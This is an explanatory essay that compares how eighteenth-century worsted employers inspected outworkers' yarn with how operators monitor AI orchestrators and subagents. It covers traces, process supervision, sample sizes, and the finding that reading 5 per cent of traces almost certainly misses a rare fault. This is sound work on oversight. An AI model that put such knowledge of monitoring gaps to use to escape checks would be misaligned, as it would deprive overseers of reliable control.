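# Monitoring and control of work split among narrow AI subagents, with lessons from the putting-out system

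## How work is split in the putting-out system and among AI subagents

The putting-out system was a way of organising manufacture before the factory. A merchant or manufacturer handed out materials to people who worked on them at home, and paid them by the piece for what they returned. The system flourished in Europe from the late Middle Ages until the nineteenth century, mostly in textiles but also in shoemaking, lockmaking and gunmaking. The employer could not see these home workers, or outworkers, doing their part of the work.

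Many AI systems now divide tasks in a similar way. An orchestrator, the agent or program in charge of the whole task, splits it into parts and gives each to a subagent, an AI agent that usually gets only the information thought necessary for its part. The orchestrator then combines the results into an answer. Like the merchant, the operator of such a system must vouch for a finished product, usually without having watched its parts being made.

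### One pound of wool

In the 1770s, the West Riding of Yorkshire had a large and growing trade in worsted, a cloth of long, combed fibres. The Victorian historian John James, in a passage republished in 2017 as *John James on the Worsted Industry’s Migration to Yorkshire, 1857*, valued the Riding's output at £1,400,000 for 1774. People of all ranks had hurried to learn some branch of the work, "some as sorters, others as combers, more as weavers", while women and children learned to spin, many of them in special schools.

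The manufacturer bought the wool and owned it until he sold the cloth. Sorters first separated the wool by quality. A comber then carried it home, combed it and brought it back, according to a Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online about the old trade. The textbook *A History of Western Society* reports that a male comber in Yorkshire earned 12 shillings or more a week and a female spinner about three and a half.

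Mules then carried the combed wool to one agent in each village, who shared it out among the cottages, according to the magazine article. *Spinners and the Law* (2013), John Styles's history of how the trade regulated its yarn, adds that the agent was often a shopkeeper, and that by 1790 manufacturers around Bradford and Halifax were sending wool forty to fifty miles. They had to send it that far because spinning required so many workers. According to a 1774 estimate, Yorkshire's spinners outnumbered its combers and weavers by more than three to one.

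The spinner received wool by weight, along with an order for yarn of a certain fineness, measured as length per pound. Yorkshire spinners wound their yarn on a reel that was usually one yard round, and 560 turns made a hank. The number of hanks in a pound was the yarn's "count". At a count of 24, a pound of wool had to come back as 24 × 560 = 13,440 yards of yarn, more than seven and a half miles. The Economic History Society's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* reports that most hand spinners made less than half a pound a day, which suggests that this took them over two days. Finer yarn is harder to spin, so pay rose with the count. In the early 1770s, the rate for a count of 24 was about a quarter higher than for 18.

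The spinner never owned the wool, but the common law did not treat her as a thief if she kept some of it. Styles explains that larceny did not cover goods the owner had willingly handed over. The employer's ordinary remedy was to sue for damages, which was hardly worth doing over a few ounces of wool, and Parliament passed several statutes so that magistrates could deal with such cases cheaply.

The agent collects the yarn and sends it back to the manufacturer, who puts it out again, this time to a weaver. The weaver returns cloth, but the manufacturer has nothing to sell until dyers and finishers complete it.

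The manufacturer could check the work only at handovers, because he saw none of it in between. He could weigh the wool before and after combing, weigh it again for the spinner, weigh and measure the yarn, and inspect the cloth. Checking was also expensive because, as Styles points out, the materials were inconsistent, the tools imprecise and the workers unequal in skill. Workers distrusted merchants too, and the textbook mentions weavers who complained that merchants delivered underweight bales.

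The wool sometimes changed owners during production. In Norwich, the older centre of the trade, some firms ran the combing and spinning and then sold the yarn to master weavers. The yarn was therefore checked as part of a sale, between a buyer and a seller whose interests could conflict. Firms in Yorkshire and Essex more often ran all the stages themselves and so suffered directly from bad yarn.

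### One request to an AI system

Suppose someone gives an AI system a spreadsheet of a company's yearly sales and asks whether the company has grown faster than its industry. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple system suited to this kind of request. It has an orchestrator and three subagents: one searches the web, one runs Python code and one reads files.

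The orchestrator first analyses the request, then breaks the task into parts, picks the tools and outlines a plan. It might ask the file reader for the sales figures, then ask the searcher for the industry's growth rate, then pass both to the coder for the comparison. Each subagent works in its own context, which is the text a model receives as input when it acts. A model can use only what is in its context, what it learned in training and what it looks up. If the spreadsheet covers 2015 to 2020 and the orchestrator's message leaves out the years, the searcher may well return a growth rate for some other period. It cannot ask the file reader for the years, because Żywot and colleagues allow messages only between the orchestrator and each subagent.

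The subagents write their results to a shared store that only the orchestrator reads. At each step, the orchestrator checks the store to see where the task stands, then either assigns another part or writes the final answer. Some builders add a reviewer agent that examines a result before the orchestrator accepts it. This system has no reviewer, but the orchestrator can have the coder run a calculation to verify a result.

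*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding out why agents behave differently from one run to the next, calls the layout with a single coordinating agent "centralized". In other systems, control passes down through several levels, agents negotiate as peers, or all agents read from and write to a common pool of messages. The centralised layout is the closest to the Yorkshire manufacturer's, since every part of the work goes out from one place and comes back to it.

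### Why builders split the work

The most obvious reason to split work is speed. Parts that do not depend on one another can run at the same time, much as spinners in a hundred cottages could work at once. Splitting can save time even when the subagents run one after another. Żywot and colleagues' system ran them this way and averaged 7.9 seconds a question, compared with 21.8 for a single agent with the same underlying model and tools.

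They trace much of that gain to shorter prompts. A single agent that uses tools has to reread its whole history at every turn, and the history grows with each search or calculation. With explicit reasoning switched on, the single agent used about 19,500 tokens (fragments of words) per question. The divided system, which works from compact summaries, used between 9,100 and 11,700. Every model has a limit on its context, and filling it takes time and money. A builder therefore has good reason to keep the spreadsheet out of the searcher's context, but doing so also leaves the searcher without the years.

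Developers also split work so that agents can specialise. Yan and colleagues describe single agents as limited by a lack of specialisation and by how much reasoning one model can manage. Subagents are less deeply specialised than the West Riding's combers and weavers, who had learned different trades. In Żywot and colleagues' main comparison, the orchestrator and all three subagents ran on the same model, and the subagents differed in their tools and tasks. Some researchers would divide work much further, in an approach called factored cognition, with each worker seeing little beyond one small piece of a problem.

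### Where an overseer can check

Anyone who oversees divided work can check what goes in, how the work is done and what comes out. An old account of a Bavarian wool manufactory, reproduced by Bibliomania, describes an employer that made all three checks on its spinners. The account sets out these checks unusually clearly, but its writer is recommending the methods to others. The employer also had more control than a Yorkshire manufacturer did, because its spinners worked under a master-clothier's inspection.

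The Bavarian works handed out wool in bundles weighing somewhat more than a pound, so that after normal waste the yarn would weigh exactly a pound. This check depends on knowing how much waste is normal. It suited worsted, because the spinner received wool that was already combed and oiled. In the woollen trade, which used shorter fibres, the same household often carded and spun the wool, and Styles notes that waste and oil could then hide a theft.

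A subagent's input is its context, meaning the instruction and any material that comes with it. Żywot and colleagues found evidence that this input matters more than one might expect. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, allowing explicit reasoning in the orchestrator raised the system's score from 12.7 to 23.0 per cent. Replacing the subagents with a model four times the size then added only 0.6 of a point. The study used small models and this was one benchmark, but the result suggests that much of what goes wrong in a divided task is caused by how the task is divided, before any subagent starts.

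Employers in the putting-out system could not watch how the work was done, but they could control the spinners' tools. The Bavarian works issued every spinner with a sealed clock reel, whose dial counted the turns. An operator of AI agents can check much more of the work, because the system can keep a trace, the stored record of what each agent read, wrote and did. A person or another program can then go through the trace step by step, which AI researchers call process supervision. This is laborious, and Yan and colleagues, who worked with five developers of multi-agent systems, describe the logs as long, unstructured and hard to compare. They also stress that the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical inputs, so a clean trace from one run is only weak evidence that the next will succeed.

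The shared store in Żywot and colleagues' system keeps key intermediate results instead of full histories. This makes it quicker to read than a trace, but an overseer who reads only the store sees what the searcher reported and may not learn which pages it passed over.

Inspecting the output is simplest, provided the inspector knows what to measure. A full pound of yarn can still be too coarse, so somebody has to check its length as well as its weight. The Bavarian clerk counted the threads in any bundle of yarn that looked too small. A note of the spinner's name then went with the yarn to the worker who wound it off, so a fault discovered late could still be traced to the spinner. In the sales example, output inspection works well for the coder's arithmetic, which anyone can rerun, but badly for the searcher's growth rate, because nobody can tell a wrong figure from a right one without checking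 the source.

### The troubles of putting-out

Employers complained most about embezzlement. Outworkers kept back some of the material and sold it, and the magazine article describes pedlars who offered cotton workers' wives trinkets in exchange for stolen scraps. The sums were probably modest for any one household. In *Peculiar Perquisites and Pernicious Practices* (1990), Randall calculates that even on a contemporary's exaggerated estimate of the losses, stolen wool would have added about 19 per cent to the earnings of a woollen spinner in the West of England. He doubts that she could have taken half that much without getting caught.

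The second problem was uneven quality, which was hard to hide in worsted because the individual threads stay visible in the finished cloth. One fraud, false and short reeling, involved both problems. The spinner delivered less yarn than the employer had paid for, and either kept the spare wool or saved herself work by spinning it coarser. This practice eventually led to salaried inspectors working in the spinning villages.

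Weak supervision lay behind both. In the earlier chapter *Embezzlement, industry and the law in England, 1500–1800* (1983), Styles reports that historians agreed almost unanimously that the difficulty of supervising workers, and embezzlement in particular, was the system's main drawback for employers. He connects this problem with the owner's distance from the place of work, but warns against making too much of the connection. Naval dockyards kept production on single sites and were still notorious for the pilfering of wood, rope and canvas. Textile production later moved into factories, where there was no "running about from cottage to cottage", according to a Victorian description of a cotton mill on Dickens Journals Online. Historians dispute how much the wish for closer oversight contributed to the move.

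Unlike a putting-out worker, a subagent has no home workshop and no wages to supplement. It may be one of many copies of the same model, all running on the operator's own computers, and the operator can record everything it reads and writes. But like the putting-out worker, it does its part without seeing the whole, and its output becomes the material for someone else's next step. The question is which of the putting-out system's three problems, embezzlement, uneven quality and weak supervision, recur under these conditions.

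## Yarn inspection in the English worsted trade, 1550 to 1800

From the late sixteenth century until machines replaced them, some hand spinners in the English worsted trade delivered less yarn than their pay covered. Styles shows that employers struggled with this fraud, called false and short reeling, for two hundred years, even though anyone with a good reel could detect it by measuring the yarn. Measuring was tedious, some employers had little reason to look for short yarn, and others feared that they would lose their spinners if they did.

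### How a hank came up short

A full Yorkshire hank was 560 turns on a one-yard reel, and pay rose with the yarn count. A maker of shalloons, a fairly coarse worsted cloth, might use counts from 18 to 36. A spinner could cheat by leaving out some turns (false reeling) or by winding all 560 on an undersized reel (short reeling).

Magistrates usually convicted people of both winding too few turns and using an undersized reel, but Styles found two cases from south-west Lancashire that separate the offences. On the same day in June 1785, Betty Dagnell, a labourer's wife from Prescot, and Ellen Atherton, a widow from nearby Huyton, were each convicted over one hank of worsted. Dagnell had used a proper reel, but her hank was 35 yards short. Atherton's hank was 15 yards short, and her reel was too small. If she had wound the full 560 turns, the reel was less than an inch under size.

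Dagnell's 35 yards were a sixteenth of a hank. Suppose a spinner takes home a pound of wool to spin at a count of 24 and leaves 35 yards out of every hank. Over 24 hanks, she leaves out 840 yards, which would weigh exactly one ounce at the proper fineness, so she can return 24 hanks and keep an ounce of wool. But the yarn she returns weighs only 15 ounces, which an employer can detect by weighing it.

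A spinner can pass the weight check by spinning the yarn a little thicker and making each hank short. If she uses the whole pound to make 24 hanks of 525 yards instead of 560, she has spun 12,600 yards, and the true count is 12,600 ÷ 560 = 22.5 instead of 24. The bundle still weighs a pound and contains 24 hanks, and each hank weighs the correct two-thirds of an ounce.

| | Honest work | Keeping some wool | Spinning coarser |
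|---|---|---|---|
| Hanks returned | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Yards in each hank | 560 | 525 | 525 |
| Weight of yarn | 16 oz | 15 oz | 16 oz |
| True count | 24 | 24 | 22.5 |
| Check that exposes the fraud | none needed | weighing or measuring | measuring only |

The spinner who does this gains no wool, but she spins a sixteenth less yarn, and coarser yarn is easier to spin. Her employer pays the rate for 24, which is about 5 per cent too much if rates rose evenly between 18 and 24.

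Catching a spinner who supplies short yarn requires measuring its length, and a partial check may miss the fraud. Counting the threads in a hank would have exposed Dagnell but perhaps not Atherton, while checking the size of the loop would have exposed only Atherton. Winding the hank off on a trusted reel exposes both frauds, but it repeats the spinner's reeling. Norfolk buyers apparently had a quick test for the loop. According to a claim of 1616, every market town in the county had two iron pins in a post, half a yard apart, so that a one-yard loop would just fit around them.

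Some of the shortfall was probably accidental. The cheapest reel, the reel staff, was a wooden rod with a crossbar at each end and no device for counting turns. Clock reels cost more, as did snap reels, which made a sound after a certain number of turns. A badly made reel could also be an inch too small without the spinner knowing. Standards varied by district, and a royal proclamation of 1636 tried to impose a few standard reels but failed. Styles thinks this variation mattered less than one might expect, because manufacturers cared mainly that spinners kept to the local standard.

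The sums at stake in each pound of yarn were small. The Economic History Society paper on spinners' pay, by Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, includes records from a workhouse at Ely where people spun 24-count yarn and averaged 1.12 pounds of it a week. At that speed a pound took more than five working days, and leaving out a sixteenth saved about a third of a day. Most spinners earned three or four pence a day, so the saving was worth roughly a penny. The employer lost a roughly similar amount on each pound, but he took in yarn from hundreds of people. Thomas Griggs, an Essex manufacturer of the 1740s and 1750s, had about 400 spinners in 22 parishes.

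### Cloth that showed the yarn and cloth that hid it

Makers of woollen cloth also put out their spinning. They complained for centuries about stolen wool but hardly mentioned short hanks. Styles finds this perplexing and thinks the most likely explanation is the cloth itself.

Woollen manufacturers fulled their cloth, working it wet until the fibres matted together, and then raised a nap on the surface, so nobody could pick out a single thread in the finished cloth. The yarn's softness and twist could matter more than its exact fineness, and employers often paid by weight, with only some allowance for fineness. A spinner paid this way had much less to gain by misstating the length of her yarn. She gained more by keeping some of the wool, since carding could hide the theft.

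Pure worsteds were not fulled, so every thread was visible in a cloth like calamanco, a glossy worsted that was often striped or flowered. The look of the cloth depended on threads of even and correct thickness. A pound of 22.5-count yarn sold as 24 could therefore spoil cloth worth far more than the penny the spinner had saved.

The serge trade of Devon and west Somerset supports this explanation. Serge had a worsted warp (the lengthwise threads) and a woollen weft (the crosswise ones), and often a nap that hid both. The trade grew very fast in the later seventeenth century. Rapid growth had already brought complaints about spinners in Essex and Norwich by the early 1600s, but false and short reeling caused little comment in the serge districts. The serge makers also bought a great deal of yarn from Ireland, so the case is not a clean test. But it suggests that employers policed a fault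 according to what it cost them later, and that the same short hank could matter much more in Norwich than in Taunton.

### Essex employers and Norwich buyers

The loudest complaints in the seventeenth century came from Essex and Norwich, where the trade had grown quickly and spinners had become hard to find. Manufacturers in the two districts chose quite different remedies because only the Essex manufacturers employed the spinners.

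Large firms in Essex made a fairly narrow range of middling and cheap cloths. Styles cites an estimate that Colchester had 50 to 100 manufacturers in the early eighteenth century, with an average of 16 to 26 weavers each and many more combers, spinners and finishers. The firm that paid for a short hank also had to weave it, so it had a strong reason to pursue the spinner. But spinners were hard to reach, because Colchester's guilds could search for faulty work only inside the borough and most of the spinning took place in the countryside.

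The manufacturers therefore went to Parliament. In 1609 they added a clause to an Act against embezzlement that fixed the dimensions for reeling and made false and short reelers liable to the same penalties as workers who stole materials. It applied only to yarn for six named Essex towns. Magistrates could order the spinner to compensate her employer or, if she could not pay, have her physically punished. Punishment was probably the main aim, since the Act describes offenders as "poor and altogether unable to make recompence". The standard of proof was low. According to Dalton's manual for magistrates, *The Country Justice*, the same Act allowed two justices to convict spinners of selling or keeping back wool or yarn on a confession or the oath of one sufficient witness. Nobody knows how often Essex employers used the law against false reeling, because the relevant records have not survived.

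Norwich specialised in an enormous and constantly changing range of fine cloths, which required an equal variety of yarns. The city reportedly had about five hundred master weavers in 1719, and a typical master employed perhaps half a dozen journeymen. Firms this small would have struggled to organise the spinning of so many yarns themselves. They bought their yarn from master woolcombers and yarn masters, who put out wool to spinners across Norfolk, Suffolk and neighbouring counties.

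The weavers held sellers responsible for defective yarn. Their company could search for it, seize it and levy fines, powers that the Privy Council confirmed in 1617 and Parliament wrote into Acts of 1650 and 1662. The searchers worked mainly where yarn entered the city or went on public sale, so they did not have to visit thousands of cottages. They left the yarn masters to deal with the spinners.

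The yarn masters fought these powers in the courts, before the Privy Council and in Parliament. In 1693 they asked Parliament to incorporate them as a company. In the quarrel that followed, the masters argued that they had far too many spinners to check all the yarn before selling it, and that dismissing a cheat did no good because she could always find work with another master. The weavers answered that the masters were knowingly allowing the fraud, that anyone could prevent it by checking the yarn, and that if the masters wanted to punish spinners they should seek a law like the Essex one.

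Styles thinks that each side was partly right. The masters could probably have checked some of the yarn. But where many masters were competing for spinners, one who dismissed or prosecuted a spinner hurt himself more than her. He also had little to gain, because yarn was sold by its fineness. A master who had paid for 24-count yarn and received 22.5 could sell it on as 24, and he lost nothing unless the weaver measured it. "Conniving" may suggest more of an arrangement than there was, since the master only had to avoid checking the yarn. A similar incentive could arise when one company supplies AI agents and another relies on their output.

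Humphries and Schneider doubt that spinners had this much choice of employer. The Economic History Society paper cites evidence that Suffolk's yarn makers met once a year in a wool hall to set a common rate of pay, and describes them as acting like a cartel. That evidence comes from the eighteenth century, so the market may have changed by then. The two accounts can also be reconciled, because employers who have agreed on a rate can still compete by being lax about short yarn. A master who overlooks a shortfall of one-sixteenth pays nearly 7 per cent more for each yard he receives, without openly breaking the agreement. This is conjecture, but it fits what happened next in Yorkshire, where employers used leniency to attract spinners.

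### Salaried inspectors

By the 1730s the old inspection system had largely gone. Colchester's corporation stopped functioning in the 1720s, and the Norwich weavers' company seems to have given up in the same decade. Criminal law remained, including an Act of 1703 that had made false and short reeling an offence anywhere in the country. The *Frauds by Workmen Act 1748*, which Styles dates to 1749, sets out the earlier penalties: the spinner forfeited twice the owner's loss plus the full costs of the prosecution, and if she did not pay at once, she faced whipping and up to fourteen days' hard labour. The new Act allowed magistrates to impose the whipping and hard labour without offering her the chance to pay, though Styles doubts that it changed much in practice.

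A law of this kind has no effect until someone measures a hank and takes the spinner before a magistrate. In the Yorkshire textile district, magistrates could be hard to find. *An eighteenth-century magistrate as detective*, a study of Samuel Lister of Little Horton, notes that Halifax parish had no resident magistrate when Lister began acting as one in 1751. A 1764 estimate put the parish's population at more than 40,000, almost all of them dependent on wool and worsted.

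Yorkshire manufacturers began to complain publicly about reeling in 1764. Their trade had grown rapidly late in the Seven Years War, so spinners were scarce. They were also moving from coarse cloths into finer ones such as calamancoes, in which bad yarn showed. That year a group of well-connected manufacturers and merchants formed a private association to enforce the law. Members' subscriptions paid for prosecutions and the salaries of at least two inspectors to find offenders. The association probably took the idea from Scotland, where a public board had employed inspectors of linen yarn since 1748. The *York Courant* reported eighteen convictions in 1764 and 1765, which Styles takes to be only a fraction of the total.

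East Anglia copied the scheme in 1768. The woolcombers and yarn masters paid for the inspectors, but only because the Norwich weavers insisted. The weavers had demanded something similar for more than a century, and they were now in a better position to get it. They were buying more Irish yarn, which made up about a sixth of the city's consumption by the 1770s, and so depended less on the local masters. The local trade had also stopped growing, so there was less competition for spinners. The *Norwich Mercury* reported one conviction in 1766 and none in 1767, but eighteen in 1769 and twenty-seven in 1770.

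In 1774, with the inspectors doing well, East Anglia's MPs secured an Act that made the penalties in the 1749 law much lighter. A spinner was now fined five shillings for a first offence instead of being whipped and sentenced to hard labour. According to the preamble, the old penalties were so severe that they had discouraged prosecutions and put honest people off spinning.

A fine of five shillings, or sixty pence, was still 15 to 20 days' earnings for most spinners, while cheating gained them about a penny on each pound of yarn. On these rough figures, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of conviction rose above about one in sixty for each pound. A whipping frightened people more than a fine, but only if they expected it to happen, and an employer who thought the punishment excessive might let the matter drop. Styles describes the change as replacing occasional terror with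 regular enforcement. He adds that English courts were giving up the public whipping of women in these decades anyway, so the preamble may not fully explain the change.

Meanwhile, the Yorkshire scheme was failing, and by 1776 inspection there had collapsed. The trade was still growing, used little Irish yarn, and had a great many manufacturers who all needed spinners. The subscription was voluntary, so any of them could leave, save the money and attract spinners by accepting short hanks. Those who stayed were paying for inspection that drove away their own spinners. Manufacturers reportedly dared not prosecute "for fear of becoming unpopular among the spinners and losing their work". A manufacturer who inspected alone could expect only to lose, although nearly all of them might have gained if everyone had inspected.

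The scheme's founders responded by getting Parliament to make it compulsory in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire under the Worsted Act of 1777. Manufacturers elected a committee, which chose and directed the inspectors, and local magistrates licensed them. Manufacturers used a lot of soap and received a refund on the excise duty. The committee's costs came out of this refund, so nobody could avoid paying by resigning. Inspectors could also bring cases themselves, so prosecution no longer depended on an employer being willing to make himself unpopular.

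The inspectors went from village to village on regular circuits and kept detailed paper records, and the committee monitored their work. These methods came from the excise service. Convictions rose quickly and steeply as a result. Cheshire's records list eight convictions for false and short reeling of worsted in total from 1770 to 1774, and about 56 a year from 1778 to 1782. The West Riding's records are less complete, but they list well over two hundred convictions for 1780 alone.

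Most other worsted-spinning counties obtained similar Acts over the next fifteen years. Norfolk and Norwich were last, in 1791, when machines were about to make hand spinners redundant. The inspectors outlasted the hand spinners, and the historian Barry Godfrey has studied how they policed theft from West Riding factories between 1840 and 1880.

### What the convictions measure

Convictions in Cheshire rose from fewer than two a year to 56, an increase of about thirty-five times. This does not show that fraud rose nearly as much, because convictions also depend on how likely it is that somebody measures the yarn, and that whoever finds it short takes the case to a magistrate and wins. The 1777 Act raised both of those chances, and there is no sign that the spinners' behaviour changed suddenly.

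Convictions and fraud can move in opposite directions. Around 1776, Yorkshire manufacturers knowingly accepted short hanks to keep their spinners, so the fraud had probably never been safer for them. Prosecutions all but stopped at the same time. Someone with only the court records might have concluded that the county's spinners had become more honest.

Soderlund's *Resistance from the Margins* (2006) presents the Yorkshire spinners' pilfering as everyday resistance, through which they supplemented their wages with wool and yarn. It argues that pilfering was so widespread that manufacturers created an industrial police force, and that the limits of that force later helped push them towards new machinery and ways of organising work. Styles objects to explanations that start in the 1760s, because employers had been complaining about the same fraud since about 1600. The remedy they chose depended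 on how their trade was organised and what kinds of regulation the state would support. The surge in convictions after 1777 cannot settle the disagreement, because it would have looked much the same if the fraud was growing or if it was a long-standing problem that was not growing.

We also can't tell from the figures whether the inspectors reduced cheating. Less cheating should eventually have led to fewer convictions, but convictions would also have fallen if the inspectors had grown lazy, or if spinners had learned when to expect them and put away the short reel for the day. To find out how much short yarn he was getting, a manufacturer would have had to pick hanks at random, regardless of who had spun them, and count how many were short. An inspector whose job is to catch offenders will go where he expects to find them, so his results will exaggerate how common the fraud is.

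### What a sample can catch

The yarn masters of 1693 were surely right that they could not measure everything. If each of Griggs's 400 spinners returned one pound a week at a count of 24, measuring every hank would take more than five million turns of the reel. At one turn a second, that is nearly 1,500 hours of work a week, or about 25 clerks working sixty hours each. An employer in this position can only check a sample, and simple probability determines how much the sample will catch.

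Suppose he measures a share *f* of the hanks, chosen at random, and that *m* of all the hanks are short. Any one short hank escapes with probability 1 − *f*. If each hank has the same independent chance of being in the sample, all *m* escape with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

Sampling is much better at finding habitual faults than rare ones. If he measures 5 per cent of the hanks, he has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single short one. With ten short hanks, his chance of finding at least one is about 40 per cent, and with fifty it is about 92 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one short hank, he must measure about 6 per cent of the hanks if fifty are short, about 26 per cent if ten are, and 95 per cent if only one is.

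Modern inspectors use the same reasoning. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) uses an equivalent formula, with the number of samples as the exponent. If 1 per cent of a large supply breaks the rules, an inspector needs about 300 random samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

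The employer's chance of catching a cheat depends heavily on how he draws the sample. If he picks one bundle in twenty and measures every hank in it, a spinner who has shortened all 24 of hers still has a 95 per cent chance of escaping that week. If he takes one hank at random from every bundle, he measures slightly less yarn in total and is certain to catch her. For Griggs's 400 spinners this would take about 62 hours a week at the same speed, roughly one clerk's time. On this point the Norwich weavers had a stronger argument than the yarn masters. An employer could not check all the yarn, but he did not need to in order to catch anyone who shortened every hank. A spinner who shortened only one hank in 24 would still escape 23 times out of 24, though she would gain very little.

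A careful cheat will spread the fraud over many items, and nuclear inspectors plan for this. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency judge their checks mainly by the chance of finding at least one defective item, assuming that somebody has diverted a set quantity of material. They calculate this chance for a range of cases, starting with a few items that have gross defects. A comparable case in yarn might be a spinner who wants to steal a pound of wool. If she takes it all from one bundle, the employer will notice as soon as he weighs that bundle. If she takes an ounce from each of sixteen bundles, and he examines one bundle in twenty, he has about a 56 per cent chance of examining at least one of the sixteen. If he notices so small a shortfall in only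 half of the short bundles he examines, his chance of catching her drops to about 33 per cent.

A clean sample also doesn't prove that the rest of the batch is free of faults. Guidance on inspecting consignments from the plant-health body NAPPO explains that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only show with a stated level of confidence that it is rarer than some limit. An employer who measured sixty random hanks and found them all correct could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty of the rest were short. That was good enough for yarn, because a missed short hank did limited damage. But an operator who reads a random 5 per cent of subagents' traces has a 95 per cent chance of missing a mistake that happens only once, however much harm it does.

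## Why production moved into factories, and whether oversight was the reason

When Parliament made yarn inspection compulsory in Yorkshire in 1777, most English spinners still worked at home. Two generations later, most spinning took place in mills, where an overlooker could watch the workers all day. Employers may have built the mills for this oversight. If so, the move into mills is evidence that checking finished work at handovers was not good enough, but it is much weaker evidence if employers had other reasons.

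### Marglin's case for supervision

The economist Stephen Marglin argued in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974) that supervision was the reason production moved into factories. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, describes two steps in his account. First, under the putting-out system, merchants split production into small tasks and kept control of buying materials and selling goods. Outworkers still decided when and how hard to work, and could keep back some of the material. The factory then took those choices away. Marglin thought the key to its success was "the substitution of capitalists' for workers' control of the production process". He believed that factories got more labour out of workers and let owners keep more of the proceeds, but did not get more product from the same labour and materials.

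His best evidence is that cottages and early factories often used the same techniques. People spun on jennies, wove on handlooms and made files in both. If the tools were the same, they cannot explain why production moved into factories.

The argument also needs three other things to be true. First, supervision had to save more than it cost, even though putting-out was already very cheap. Langlois (2020), in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory System*, points out that farming left country people idle for part of the year, so they would work for little. They also owned their tools, so a merchant had hardly any fixed costs to cover in a slump. Second, factories had to succeed without powered machinery often enough to show that supervision could pay by itself. Third, the problems that supervision was supposed to cure had to shrink once the workers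 were in factories.

Marglin also has to explain why factories appeared when they did. Langlois thinks that embezzlement and bad work became serious only after 1750, when demand for yarn outran the supply of spinners. Higher piece rates may not have helped much, since some outworkers responded by working less. The worsted records fit this link between high demand and misconduct, but they show the problems starting earlier. A boom in Essex and Norwich in the early 1600s brought the same complaints, but it led to searchers and statutes instead of factories.

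### Landes and the machines

The historian David Landes replied to Marglin in 1986. He accepted that the factory gave employers control over the work, and according to Berg, Marglin had taken much of that point from Landes's own earlier book. But Landes thought control was not enough. He argued that the factory succeeded in Britain because of machines and engines, "not the wish, but the muscle", and that without them it could not have overcome the low cost of dispersed work. In his view, the carding machine, the water frame and the mule were so far ahead of hand labour that a mill could have paid whatever wages it took to find workers and still made money.

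The history of factories without engines supports him. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *Factory Discipline* (1999), a UC Davis course chapter, that employers tried the factory system in hand frame knitting and in the handloom weaving of cotton and silk, but it failed in these trades before powered machines arrived. Employers did set up workshops when theft or bad work was unusually expensive, as with fine Spanish wool, but Langlois notes that there were few of these in the heyday of putting-out. There should have been many if supervision had generally paid for itself.

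Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769 as a small machine turned by a handle, and a replica in the Science Museum in London spins well. This is a problem for Landes's account, which described the water frame as a factory machine from the start. Berg quotes a historian who infers that Arkwright's partnership deliberately kept it out of cottages, because people at home would have copied it and the partners would have lost control of the patent. They licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time the patent fell in 1785, nobody thought of using the technique on a smaller scale. So the partners' wish to control copying, rather than to control spinners, may well have put this machine into factories.

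The spinning jenny was first used in cottages. Early versions had 12 to 16 spindles, and hundreds of people built their own. Later versions had 100 or 200 spindles and often stood in workshops. The new machines' advantages alone don't explain how widely they spread. Berg cites figures of 20,000 jennies and about 200 Arkwright-type mills in England on the eve of the French Revolution, compared with fewer than 900 jennies and eight water-frame mills in France.

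Even a steam engine did not strictly require a factory. Some silk weavers worked at home in "cottage factories" that drew power from a central source. Langlois regards this as barely possible, and it was unusual. But he also repeats a question from the economist Axel Leijonhufvud: if factories existed because many machines had to share one engine, why did they survive the arrival of small electric motors?

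### Under one roof without a supervisor

Many nineteenth-century employers gathered their workers into one building and then left them alone. Langlois therefore defines the factory by what the owner checks. A merchant who puts out work checks the finished product, while a factory owner, or someone he hires, checks the work as it is being done.

| | Where people worked | Who controlled hours and pace | What the owner checked |
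|---|---|---|---|
| Putting-out | Their own homes | The household | Finished work |
| Rented workshop | The owner's premises | Each worker | Finished work and payment of rent |
| Inside contracting | The owner's premises | The contractor | The contractor's output |
| Disciplined factory | The owner's premises | The owner | Attendance and conduct as well as output |

The UC Davis chapter estimates that more than 30,000 framework knitters in the hosiery trade worked in rented workshops by the 1840s. A knitter might pay a shilling a week for a frame worth 120 shillings, a gross return to the owner of about 43 per cent a year. The rent was the same however much the knitter produced, so the owner earned as much from a slow worker as from a fast one. The shops stayed open for 14 to 17 hours a day, and people came and went as they liked. One knitter said that there was "no regular superintendence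 whatever". Other hosiery workers still knitted at home, and Parliament passed another Act against embezzlement in the trade in 1843, more than seventy years after Arkwright's patent.

These workers kept very irregular hours, but an employer with enough of them still got fairly steady output. In one group of 120 domestic knitters in 1845, an individual's weekly output typically varied by about 54 per cent of its average, but the group's total varied by only 7 per cent because some knitters were busy while others were idle.

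Inside contracting combined a factory building with something close to putting-out. A contractor agreed a price with the owner for a certain output, then hired and ran a crew on the owner's premises. The contractor, rather than the owner, supervised the work. In the Lancashire cotton mills of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, master spinners were paid a piece rate to work the owner's mules with the owner's power and cotton, and they managed their own assistants. American gunmakers used inside contractors for much of the nineteenth century.

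In the cottage, the head of the household directed the work of spouse, children and sometimes hired hands, quite possibly more strictly than a factory overlooker would have done. Langlois concludes that the factory transferred supervision of the work process from the household to the owner rather than introducing it.

### What discipline was worth

The economist Oliver Williamson gave supervision a different role than Marglin did. He focused on transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging and checking exchanges rather than of making things. Each time wool or yarn changed hands, somebody had to carry it, weigh it and argue about its quality, and half-finished goods piled up between the stages. In his view, a factory owner who directed everyone could cut these costs, and both owner and workers might gain.

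The losses from embezzlement are easy to overrate as a reason for the move into factories. Langlois cites the historian S. R. H. Jones, who observed that merchants expected some theft and paid lower rates to allow for it. Some also paid in goods instead of money. A merchant who has already deducted the expected loss from the spinner's pay saves much less by preventing it.

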